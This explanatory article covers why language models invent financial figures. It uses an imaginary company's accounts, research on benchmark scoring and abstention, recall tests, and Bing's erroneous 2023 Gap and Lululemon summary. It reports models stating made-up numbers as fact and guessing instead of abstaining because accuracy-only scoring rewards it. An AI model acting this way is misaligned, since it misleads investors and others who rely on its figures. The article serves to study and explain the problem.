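# Invented numbers in AI-generated analysis of companies and markets

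## How a language model comes to write a figure with no source

A large language model is a program that produces text by estimating what is likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people who follow companies and markets now use them to summarise quarterly results, answer questions about accounts and build spreadsheets that estimate what a business is worth. Many of the numbers in this output come from a document, but sometimes the model writes a profit margin or growth rate that appears in none of the material it had to work from, in a sentence that reads like the ones around it. In a well-known early case, Microsoft's demonstration of its Bing chatbot in February 2023 included wrong figures in summaries of results from the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon.

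Computer scientists call a model's confident falsehoods "hallucinations", a term that also covers made-up citations and biographies. The term is too broad for financial figures, because a number in a company summary can be wrong in several ways, which have different causes and remedies and take some basic accounting to tell apart.

### One company and its numbers

Tarn Kettles is an imaginary maker of kitchen goods with shares on an American stock exchange. The law requires it to submit regular reports, called filings, to the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It submits a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters and a 10-K for the full year. Its 10-Q for the third quarter of 2025 contains these lines, in millions of dollars, with figures for the same quarter a year earlier for comparison.

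| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | 180 |
| Cost of goods sold | 120 | 117 |
| Gross profit | 80 | 63 |
| Operating expenses | 56 | 45 |
| Operating profit | 24 | 18 |
| Interest and tax | 9 | 6 |
| Net profit | 15 | 12 |

Gross margin is gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the goods sold) as a share of revenue, here 80/200, or 40%. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of running the business (wages, rent, advertising) and is 24/200, or 12%. Earnings per share are net profit divided by the number of shares. Tarn has 30 million shares, so the figure is $0.50.

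These are reported figures, which follow the accounting rules. Companies often also publish adjusted figures, which leave out items that management considers unusual. Tarn's operating expenses include $6 million for closing a warehouse. Without that charge, operating profit is $30 million and the adjusted operating margin is 15%. If the difference is taxed at 25%, adjusted earnings per share are $0.65. Both sets of numbers are true, and they may appear a few lines apart in a press release.

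Suppose a model summarises a company's quarterly filing and writes that online orders made up 31% of sales. The filing does not split sales between shops and the web, and 31% cannot be calculated from the figures it gives. The 31% is an invented figure, which is a number presented as fact that neither appears in any source the system had nor can be calculated from those sources.

If the summary gives gross margin as 35%, it has used a real figure from the wrong year, 2024. This is a misread figure, and so is an adjusted operating margin of 15% given without the word "adjusted", or revenue of $200,000 taken from a table headed "in thousands". A miscalculated figure comes from correct inputs and a mistake in the calculation. For example, revenue rose from $180 million to $200 million, an increase of 11.1%, but a model that divides the $20 million increase by $200 million instead of $180 million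 will write 10%.

A forecast has to contain numbers with no source. An analyst valuing Tarn might assume that revenue will grow by 8% a year, which is legitimate as long as the analyst labels the figure as an assumption in the spreadsheet. The same 8% becomes an invented figure if it appears in a cell marked "company guidance" when Tarn has issued no guidance.

These kinds of figures differ in how hard they are to check. A checker can find the 35% one column over in the filing, and can redo the growth calculation in seconds, but has to go through the whole document to establish that the 31% isn't there.

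### Digits as likely continuations

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as

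p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of the next token given the ones before it.

Language models process numbers as they do words, in tokens whose size depends on the model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen family split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. A gross margin of 38.5% might come out as "3", "8", ".", "5" in the first group and as "38", ".", "5" in the second.

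When the text of Tarn's 10-Q is in the model's input, "40" is by far the most likely continuation of "Tarn's gross margin was". Without the filing, the probability spreads over values that are usual for such margins, perhaps 34, 38, 41 or 45. The software still picks one, and producing a plausible margin takes no more computation than producing the true one. Nothing in the process marks whether a figure came from a passage in the input or from general patterns in sentences about margins.

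There is some direct evidence that a model's wrong digits partly reflect how common each digit is in its training text. Benford's law is the observation that in many natural collections of numbers, including economic records, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, confirmed that a large public training corpus has this skew, then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many low digits. In Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the output, where an even spread would be 10%. The bias towards low digits was stronger still in the first wrong digit of each wrong answer, as one would expect if models default to common digits when the calculation fails. Switching off a small set of internal units that favoured particular digits corrected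 some of the errors. These were small models doing school arithmetic, so the result is little guide to how often a current system gets a company's margin wrong.

### Facts that training cannot supply

Most of the theory of why models make things up instead of stopping comes from one line of work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech later published in revised form in *Nature*, divides the problem between two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and make fewer errors.

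Their account of pretraining begins by distinguishing patterns from arbitrary facts. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely misspells. But a person's date of birth cannot be worked out from other people's, so if it was missing from the training text, the model can get it right only by luck.

The formal version compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for that task: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Test the classifier on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and call its share of mistakes the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

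error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, where there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. For birthdays that were not in the training text, the classifier can do little better than guess, so it is wrong about half the time. Doubling that error rate means that the language model is nearly always wrong when it generates such a birthday.

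Nobody has a list of the facts a corpus leaves out, so Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method from Alan Turing. In a sample, the share of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be one not yet seen. A pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts should therefore be at least roughly the share of training facts that occur only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not identify which dates will be wrong, but the errors should be concentrated among facts that are rarely repeated. Models make almost no errors on the capitals of countries, which recur constantly.

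Company accounts contain both sorts of fact. Newspapers repeat the annual revenue of a famous company thousands of times, but the operating margin of a small manufacturer in one quarter of 2016 may appear in only one filing. The theorem applies only loosely to margins, because its proof assumes answers that are random and unrelated to each other, whereas a retailer's gross margin this quarter is usually close to last quarter's. A model can use that pattern to produce a figure that is wrong but close to the true one, and an error of two percentage points is harder to notice than an absurd figure.

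Gaps in the training text explain only some fabrication, according to Kalai and colleagues. Academic references appear often in that text, on personal pages and in other papers, yet models have been notorious for fabricating them. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores such records less reliably than a database of titles would. They also argue that fabrication is avoidable. A program that answered a stored list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining does not produce such a program because it would be a bad model of human language.

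### Scoring that pays for a guess

Post-training ought to teach a model to abstain, which means saying that it cannot give a figure instead of guessing, when it lacks the information. According to Kalai and colleagues, the way the field scores models discourages this. A typical benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing someone's birthday at random therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know", because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so models continue to answer when they lack the information.

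Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from giving it. That is more than the zero for abstaining when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiply out, and the term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. Answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

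With the threshold t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. At 0.75 it loses 3, and at 0.9 it loses 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists the middle penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.) Suppose a model's best candidate for Tarn's gross margin has a 60% chance of being correct. Under plain accuracy scoring, the answer has an expected score of 0.6, so the model should give it. With the threshold at 0.75, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

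Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring models by accuracy discourages measures that reduce errors. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA, and added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers had been right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard. With one point deducted for each error, however, the safeguard raises Gemini's average score on the same responses from 0.43 to 0.52.

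Telling the model the penalty helps less than the algebra implies. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero when a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, which is worse than always abstaining. Small open models barely respond to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the wording of an instruction can make a model abstain without making it take account of its chance of being right.

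Researchers disagree about whether incentives are the main cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives but do not separate their effects by experiment. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) places the cause in the architecture, arguing that a system that must continue a sequence, with no contact with the world, will fill gaps however it is scored. That claim is too strong, because the way a company builds and trains a language model can greatly change how often it abstains instead of filling a gap. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, the company's o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

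Studies of models' internals also suggest that models often have the information they need to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten open models favoured an answer over a phrase such as "I don't know" just before the first token of a reply. The measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% to 41%, depending on the model). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B tracked its error rate closely, but that the model kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. If that confidence matched the true chance of being right, this cut-off would make sense where a wrong answer loses about 0.6 of the point that a right answer earns. Someone about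 to trade on an earnings figure is likely to lose considerably more from a wrong one.

### Why accuracy does not measure fabrication

A benchmark that reports only accuracy does not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so it cannot show how often a system makes something up. The table compares two hypothetical systems that answer the same 100 questions about company accounts. The guess rate in the last column is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions.

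| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| System B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 10% |

System A is more accurate, but it gave false answers to 30 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly, or 75%. System B gave false answers to 5 of the 50 it missed. A user who relies on every answer will be wrong a third of the time with System A (30 of 90 answers) and one time in eleven with System B (5 of 55).

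Which system is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error loses L points, System A scores 60 − 30L and System B scores 50 − 5L, so the scores are equal at L = 0.4. System B scores higher when L is above that, and at the 3-point penalty it leads 35 to −30. Real pairs of models show much the same pattern. In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%) but gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, against 26%. Their guess rates were therefore 99% and 33%.

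*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test of recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, reports nearly the same measure under the name "hallucination rate". Its denominator also includes partly correct answers, so the rate is slightly lower when a model gives many of them. The most accurate model on the firm's current list (*All evaluations*) still does not have the lowest hallucination rate.

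The guess rate is also misleading without accuracy beside it. A system that abstains from every question gets a perfect score of 0%, while one that answers 99 questions correctly and the last one wrongly gets 100%. The rate also doesn't distinguish invented figures from other wrong ones. In a closed-book test, where the model answers from training with no document or search, a wrong number is usually invented because there is no table to misread. When the input includes a filing, a wrong answer may just as easily be last year's margin or a division error, and the only way to tell is to examine the individual errors.

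### What developers add to the model

Few people who use a language model for financial work rely on its memory alone. Retrieval finds passages in documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. An agent is a model that works in many steps, choosing and using tools such as search, a calculator or a spreadsheet. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, such as questions about accounts with their correct answers.

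Retrieval, calculators and fine-tuning each address a different part of the problem. Retrieval can supply the missing 40%, along with last year's 35% and every other percentage on the page. A calculator will divide 20 by 180 correctly, but it will do the same with any wrong inputs the model passes to it. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. Their argument about scoring applies wherever a model gets its information. Under accuracy grading, a guess still earns a better expected score than admitting uncertainty when a search returns no clear answer.

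## Bing's summary of the Gap and Lululemon results, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft showed reporters a new version of its search engine, Bing, which combined web search with a language model from OpenAI to give written answers to users' questions, with links to sources. The chatbot also ran in a side panel of Microsoft's web browser, Edge, where it could use the contents of the page the user had open. In its launch announcement, Microsoft suggested asking the side panel for the key takeaways of a long financial report, then for a table comparing the company with a competitor.

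At Bing's launch demo, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi opened Gap's investor relations site and asked Bing for the key takeaways from the company's third-quarter results of November 2022, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, a CNBC report reprinted by the South Western Times. Bing produced a summary, which Mehdi called "a massive time savings". He then asked for a comparison with the sportswear company Lululemon, and Bing put the two sets of results in a table. The searches were real, but Microsoft had recorded them the day before, as Kniskern noted in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*. Microsoft therefore had time to check the answers before showing them.

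The errors became public six days after the event, when Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on dkb.blog. Brereton told CNBC that he had not set out to find mistakes, but had looked more closely at the answers while writing a comparison of Microsoft's launch with Google's. He checked Bing's numbers one by one against the companies' quarterly earnings releases.

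### Bing's figures and the companies' own

The table compares the wrong figures in the demonstration with the figures Gap Inc. (2022) and Lululemon (2022) published for the quarter. "No known source" means the figure does not appear in the text of the company's release and matches no obvious calculation from it.

| | Bing's figure | Company's figure | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% reported) | Misread: right number, wrong label |
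| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% reported) | Possibly miscalculated |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 reported) | No known source |
| Gap, sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Fourth-quarter decline in the mid-single digits | No known source |
| Gap, full-year operating margin outlook | About 7% | None | Possibly misread from 2021 |
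| Gap, full-year earnings per share outlook | $1.60 to $1.75 | None | Possibly misread from 2021 |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million | No known source |
| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion | No known source |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | No known source |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | No known source |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | Possibly misread from 2021 |

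The sales outlook was probably the most damaging error for an investor. Gap expected its sales to fall in the coming quarter, but Bing's summary showed them growing by more than 10% over the year. The summary also said Gap had "reaffirmed" its full-year guidance, which Gap had withdrawn in August.

Four of the ten figures that Brereton quoted from Bing's Gap summary were right, although he wrote that Bing had got all the numbers in Gap's report wrong. Bing's opening sentence correctly gave net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2%, and a 1% rise in comparable sales. Bing was also right that merchandise margin, which leaves out rent and similar costs, fell by 370 basis points, or 3.7 percentage points. Brereton marked this as an error because he swapped the reported and adjusted figures. Gap's merchandise margin fell by 480 basis points as reported and by 370 after adjustment, and Bing's sentence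 was about adjusted results.

### Where the wrong numbers could have come from

The error in Gap's gross margin is the only one that is clearly a misreading. Gap's release gives two figures in one sentence: 37.4% as reported, and 38.7% without $53 million of impairment charges (reductions in the recorded value of assets) on its Yeezy Gap clothing line. Bing's summary wrongly described the 37.4% figure as excluding those charges.

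The operating margin of 5.9% is harder to classify. Brereton called it "completely made up", and it appears nowhere in the release. It does follow from the release by a half-finished calculation, however. Gap's reported operating profit was $186 million on sales of $4,040 million, or 4.6%. That profit included an $83 million gain from selling a British distribution centre, and it was lower by the $53 million of impairment charges. To get the adjusted margin, Gap removed both:

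(186 − 83 + 53) / 4,040 = 156 / 4,040 = 3.9%.

Adding back the charges but forgetting to take out the gain produces Bing's figure:

(186 + 53) / 4,040 = 239 / 4,040 = 5.9%.

If the number arose this way, it was miscalculated, not invented. The match could also be luck. Adding, subtracting or ignoring each of the two items gives nine possible margins between 1.2% and 8.0%, and a random figure from that range, to one decimal place, would match one of them about one time in eight. Bing's description, "adjusted for impairment charges", supports the calculation, because 5.9% is the only one of the nine that fits it. But the description also mentioned restructuring costs, for which Gap made no adjustment.

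The same approach fails for Gap's earnings per share. Bing's summary described the $0.42 as adjusted for impairment, restructuring and "tax impacts". Removing the tax benefit of about $0.33 from Gap's adjusted figure of $0.71 gives $0.38, and removing the $0.31 benefit from the reported $0.77 gives $0.46, neither of which matches. Bing's figure of 58.7% for Lululemon's gross margin is no easier to reconstruct. The margin fell by 1.3 points from 57.2%, and adding the change by mistake would give 58.5%, which is close to Bing's figure but doesn't match it.

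Some of the other figures match older announcements. In May 2021 Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year, the same range that Bing's summary gave for 2022. The operating margin of "about 7%" matches a forecast that Gap Inc. (2021) issued three months later, when it had already raised its earnings range to between $2.10 and $2.25. If Bing's figures came from these announcements, its outlook combined two superseded forecasts. Neither forecast explains the sales growth in the low double digits, because Gap expected growth in the low-to-mid twenties in May 2021 and about 30% in August.

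Bing's $1.65 for Lululemon also matches an older figure, the adjusted earnings per share that Lululemon (2021) reported for the second quarter of 2021. The margins for that quarter were 58.1% gross and 20.6% adjusted operating, close to Bing's 58.7% and 20.7%. The model may have learned the old release's figures in training and reproduced them imperfectly, or a search may have returned the release. The model may also have simply invented $1.65 as a plausible number.

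Matches with old reports are weak evidence, because a company that has published quarterly results for decades has reported many of the plausible values. Even Gap's unexplained $0.42 matches its earnings per share for the first quarter of 2018 (Gap Inc., 2019), and there is no reason to think that Bing drew on a quarter more than four years old. The match for the $1.60 to $1.75 range is stronger evidence, since both ends match and both the old and new figures are full-year forecasts. That leaves six figures in the table with no known source, and they are the best candidates for invented figures in the strict sense.

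People also made mistakes with the same documents. The CNBC report in the South Western Times corrected Bing's $1.65 by giving Lululemon's adjusted earnings per share as $1.62. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023), published in *Fortune*, corrected Bing's 20.7% to an adjusted operating margin of 19.4%. Both corrections are adjusted figures for the third quarter of 2021, a year too early, and both appear in the release that the journalists were checking. Like Brereton's error over merchandise margin, they are misreadings that anyone with the release can trace in a minute or two, whereas Bing's 58.7% cannot be traced this way.

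### What access to the report did

Bing gave figures that Gap's release did not contain, even though it had at least part of the release to work from. The first sentence of its summary follows the release almost word for word, and the summary correctly attributes the fall in merchandise margin to discounting and rising commodity prices.

It is less clear how much of the document reached the model. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, Microsoft said it planned to quadruple the "grounding data" (retrieved text) it sent to the model for questions such as those about numbers from financial reports. The plan suggests that the model had been working from extracts, and missing passages would explain some of the errors. If the model never received the lines on earnings per share, it would have had a strong tendency to guess, as models do when they answer from memory.

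Bing's summary got the gross margin wrong by mixing up a number and a label that stand side by side in the release, so missing text cannot explain the error. Microsoft's remedy of sending the model more text would not fix a misreading like this, and could cause more of them by adding similar numbers to the input. The remedy was better suited to the invented figures.

### Why the errors went unnoticed

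In the same week, a promotional video for Google's chatbot Bard showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Gordon reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 8% after Reuters pointed out the error, a loss of around $100 billion in market value. Bing's demonstration contained many more errors, but Brereton complained that everyone had joined in the excitement about it without checking.

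One likely reason is that many people who follow astronomy could reject Bard's statement from memory, while hardly anyone knows Gap's quarterly operating margin. Bing's figure of 5.9% is unremarkable for a clothing retailer, and its figures for Lululemon's margins were within three percentage points of the true ones. The summary also used the right accounting terms and began with three correct numbers, so a reader who checked only the first sentence would have been reassured.

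Links to sources were supposed to make checking easier, and they helped Brereton with another part of the demonstration, a comparison of vacuum cleaners. He followed Bing's link and found that the article did not mention the faults Bing had listed. But links help only readers who open them, and they can make an answer look better supported than it is. Gordon mentions a CNN analysis in which Bing attributed answers to sources that did not contain the information.

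### Microsoft's response

Microsoft did not dispute the errors. A spokesperson said that the company had analysed the findings, that it expected the system to make mistakes "during this preview period", and that user feedback would help the models get better. A longer version of the statement, which Kniskern reproduces, added that the model had already improved in many ways in its first week of use. Microsoft did not explain in either version how the wrong figures had arisen or why it had shown them.

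Microsoft's blog post on the first week gave more detail. Besides planning to send more grounding data, the company was considering a control that would let users choose between more precise and more creative answers. The post also reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a "thumbs up". That number measures satisfaction and is a poor guide to the accuracy of financial figures. A user who has not opened Gap's release has no reason to mark down a summary for an incorrect operating margin of 5.9%, and Mehdi himself had praised the answers on stage.

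Language models and the search tools used with them have improved greatly since then, so the case does not show how reliable current systems are. Even at the time, a single demonstration could not show how often such errors occurred. Researchers measured that in later tests of search-based assistants.

On the day of the launch, The Verge's *Microsoft’s new chatbot tells you right away that fact-checking is YOUR responsibility* quoted Bing's welcome page, which warned of possible mistakes and asked users to "make sure to check the facts". To check the Gap and Lululemon table, a user had to open both companies' releases and find each number, which is most of the work that Mehdi had said the tool would save.

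## Figures supplied from memory: recall tests and a fine-tuning experiment

Some of Bing's wrong figures for Gap and Lululemon may have come from the model's memory, but an outsider cannot rule out its search engine as the source. Closed-book tests avoid this problem because the model can answer only from memory. Researchers have used them to measure which financial figures models can recall and how often they make up the ones they can't.

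### Company revenues by size and year

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked language models 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed on American stock exchanges, for financial years between 1980 and 2022. The questions differed only in the company and year, and the prompt did not mention declining to answer. The researchers chose revenue because it appears in filings as a single number, so a wrong answer points to missing knowledge rather than bad arithmetic.

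The researchers counted an answer as right if it was less than 10% away from the true revenue, and as a hallucination if it was further off. Their hallucination rate is the same measure as the guess rate.

Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right 2017 revenue for 54% of companies but the right 1995 revenue for only 6%. Filings have been available online since 1995, so public access alone was not enough for the model to memorize the figures. The researchers repeated the test on 430 companies listed throughout the 43 years, and the models again did better on recent years, so the change did not come from new companies joining the stock market. All the models did slightly worse on 2021 and 2022 than on the three years before, which the researchers could not explain. One possible reason is that people had written less about those years by the time developers collected the training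 text.

The models also answered more accurately about larger companies. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value (the total price of its shares) multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, in which models learn arbitrary facts through repeated exposure.

Wrong answers also became more common with company size, which is more surprising. The same tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. If a model is right about a small company 10% of the time, wrong 40% of the time and gives no figure 50% of the time, the changes in odds imply about 23% right, 45% wrong and 32% with no figure for a company ten times larger. A figure about the larger company is more likely to be true (34% against 20%), but the guess rate, which is how often the model gives a wrong figure rather than none when it doesn't give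 the right one, rises from 44% to 58%. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about recent years and well-known companies.

The 10% margin makes these results look more useful to an investor than they are. If a company's revenue grows by 5% a year, for example, last year's revenue counts as a right answer for this year. The share of answers that are exactly right must therefore be lower than the published rates. The researchers found similar patterns with margins of 5% and 20%, so the margin does not explain the effects of size and year.

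Figures from memory can also affect advice. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for the past revenues of 2,751 companies, then for a forecast, and then for a recommendation to buy or sell, with the option of saying it did not know enough. It was more likely to recommend buying large companies and more likely to decline to judge small ones. The effect was slight. A tenfold increase in market value raised the odds of a "buy" by about 8%. The experiment covered only one year and does not separate the effect of remembered revenue from that of everything else the model had learned about famous companies.

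### Figures from after the training cutoff

Economists had been testing whether language models can forecast by asking them to "predict" past events. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) suspected that the models were remembering the outcomes. In *The Memorization Problem*, they asked GPT-4o for economic statistics, stock index levels and share prices from 1990 to early 2025. The model's training data end in October 2023, so any exact figure it gives for a later date is invented, even if it turns out to be close.

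The table shows average errors before and after the cutoff, and how often the model gave no figure after the cutoff. The researchers sorted companies into five groups by market value, and the table includes the groups with the highest and lowest values.

| Figure requested | Average error before cutoff | Average error after cutoff | No figure given after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 0 of 17 |
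| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 0 of 17 |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% | 62 of 354 |
| S&P 500, with the two previous closes supplied | 0.50% | 0.64% | 35 of 354 |
| Month-end share price, largest companies | 11.29% | 27.32% | 348 of 738 |
| Month-end share price, smallest companies | 24.70% | 97.83% | 479 of 717 |
| Smallest companies, with the two previous prices supplied | 10.80% | 25.56% | 184 of 717 |

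GPT-4o gave a closing level of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, for 292 of the 354 trading days after its training cutoff. Nearly all of these guesses were too low, which is consistent with a model giving levels typical of its training period while the market kept rising. Its guesses for the unemployment rate were off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the rate moves slowly. A reader would have trouble noticing an error that small.

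Supplying the two previous closes made the invented figures much harder to detect. The model's average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, almost the same as the 0.61% for days it could remember. But it got the direction of the day's move right only 54% of the time, little better than chance, so the earlier closes had given it a good starting point but no knowledge of the day itself. Under a 10% margin like the one Shah and colleagues used, most of these guesses would presumably count as correct.

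The model also abstained less often when it was given the extra prices. For the smallest companies, it gave no price in 67% of the months after its cutoff when it had only the name and date, but in 26% when it also had the two previous prices. Those prices make a plausible answer easy to write, even though they don't contain the correct one. Similarly, if a retrieval system finds last quarter's margin but not this quarter's, the model may give a reasonable-looking number where it would otherwise have abstained.

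For dates after the cutoff, the model declined to give a share price in two thirds of cases for the smallest companies but in fewer than half for the largest, although it had no information about either. Abstention varied with company size in much the same way in the revenue test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked for a confidence score with every answer. The scores did not help identify bad guesses of share prices after the cutoff, because their correlation with error was close to zero in all five size groups.

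Some wrong prices from before the cutoff may not be inventions. GPT-4o's month-end share prices were off by an average of 0.4% for Meta and 36% for Apple. The researchers suggest that the model memorised older prices less firmly, and Apple has the longer history. Another possible cause is share splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. Price charts usually restate old prices to allow for later splits, so the original and restated prices for a date can both be correct. Apple split its shares several times in this period and Meta never did. Most of the wrong prices for Apple were too low, as they would be if the model had learned restated prices and mistaken them for the originals.

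How often GPT-4o followed an instruction to withhold figures depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. In one test, the researchers told the model to use no information from after 2010, then asked for economic growth in later quarters, which it knew. When the instruction was in both the user's message and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer sets), the model gave no figure for 38 of 51 quarters. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the model declined to answer for one quarter and was almost perfectly accurate on the other 50. A firm that puts a rule about withholding answers only in the system prompt should therefore test whether the model follows it.

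### Guess rates of current models

The models in these two studies are old, and nobody appears to have published revenue test results for the leading models of late 2026. The closest current evidence is AA-Omniscience, a recall test from Artificial Analysis. Unlike the revenue test, it explicitly allows models to abstain. According to Jackson and colleagues, the prompt states that admitting not knowing is better than answering wrongly.

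Even so, some of the strongest models guess more often than they abstain. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a guess rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest before answering. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting may also matter, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In October, however, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the two figures for Carbon may not come from the same set of questions.

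A model can have a high guess rate and still give few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the current list, answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Its guess rate was roughly 57%, because those wrong answers made up 12 of the 21 percentage points it did not get right. A model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess, but a user who asks about an obscure company is more likely to get a guess.

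These rates cover general knowledge in six fields, including business, law, health and software. Artificial Analysis publishes net scores by field, scaled relative to other models, but no guess rate for business or finance. The overall ranking may not hold for company figures. In the first edition of the test, in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score overall, but GPT-5.1 had the best on business questions. The test is also stricter about numbers than the revenue study. An answer has to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, so a revenue figure that is 5% too high would fail this test but pass in the revenue study.

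Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently guess less. A model's guess rate therefore seems to depend more on how its developer trains it than on its size, so a bank or software firm that fine-tunes a model on financial material might also change how often it guesses.

### Training a model on financial writing

Firms often fine-tune a general model to make it write more like an analyst. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested how this affects invented figures in summaries. In this test the model has a document in its input, so it could leave out any figure the document does not contain.

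They compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral:

- The base version had only its maker's general training in following instructions.
- The prose version had further training on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial summaries, key points and risk factors.
- The calculation version had that training plus about 500 questions on accounting and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.

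Each version summarised 240 short texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from real 10-K reports. Half contained amounts, such as revenue in dollars, and the rest contained no amounts but could include percentages.

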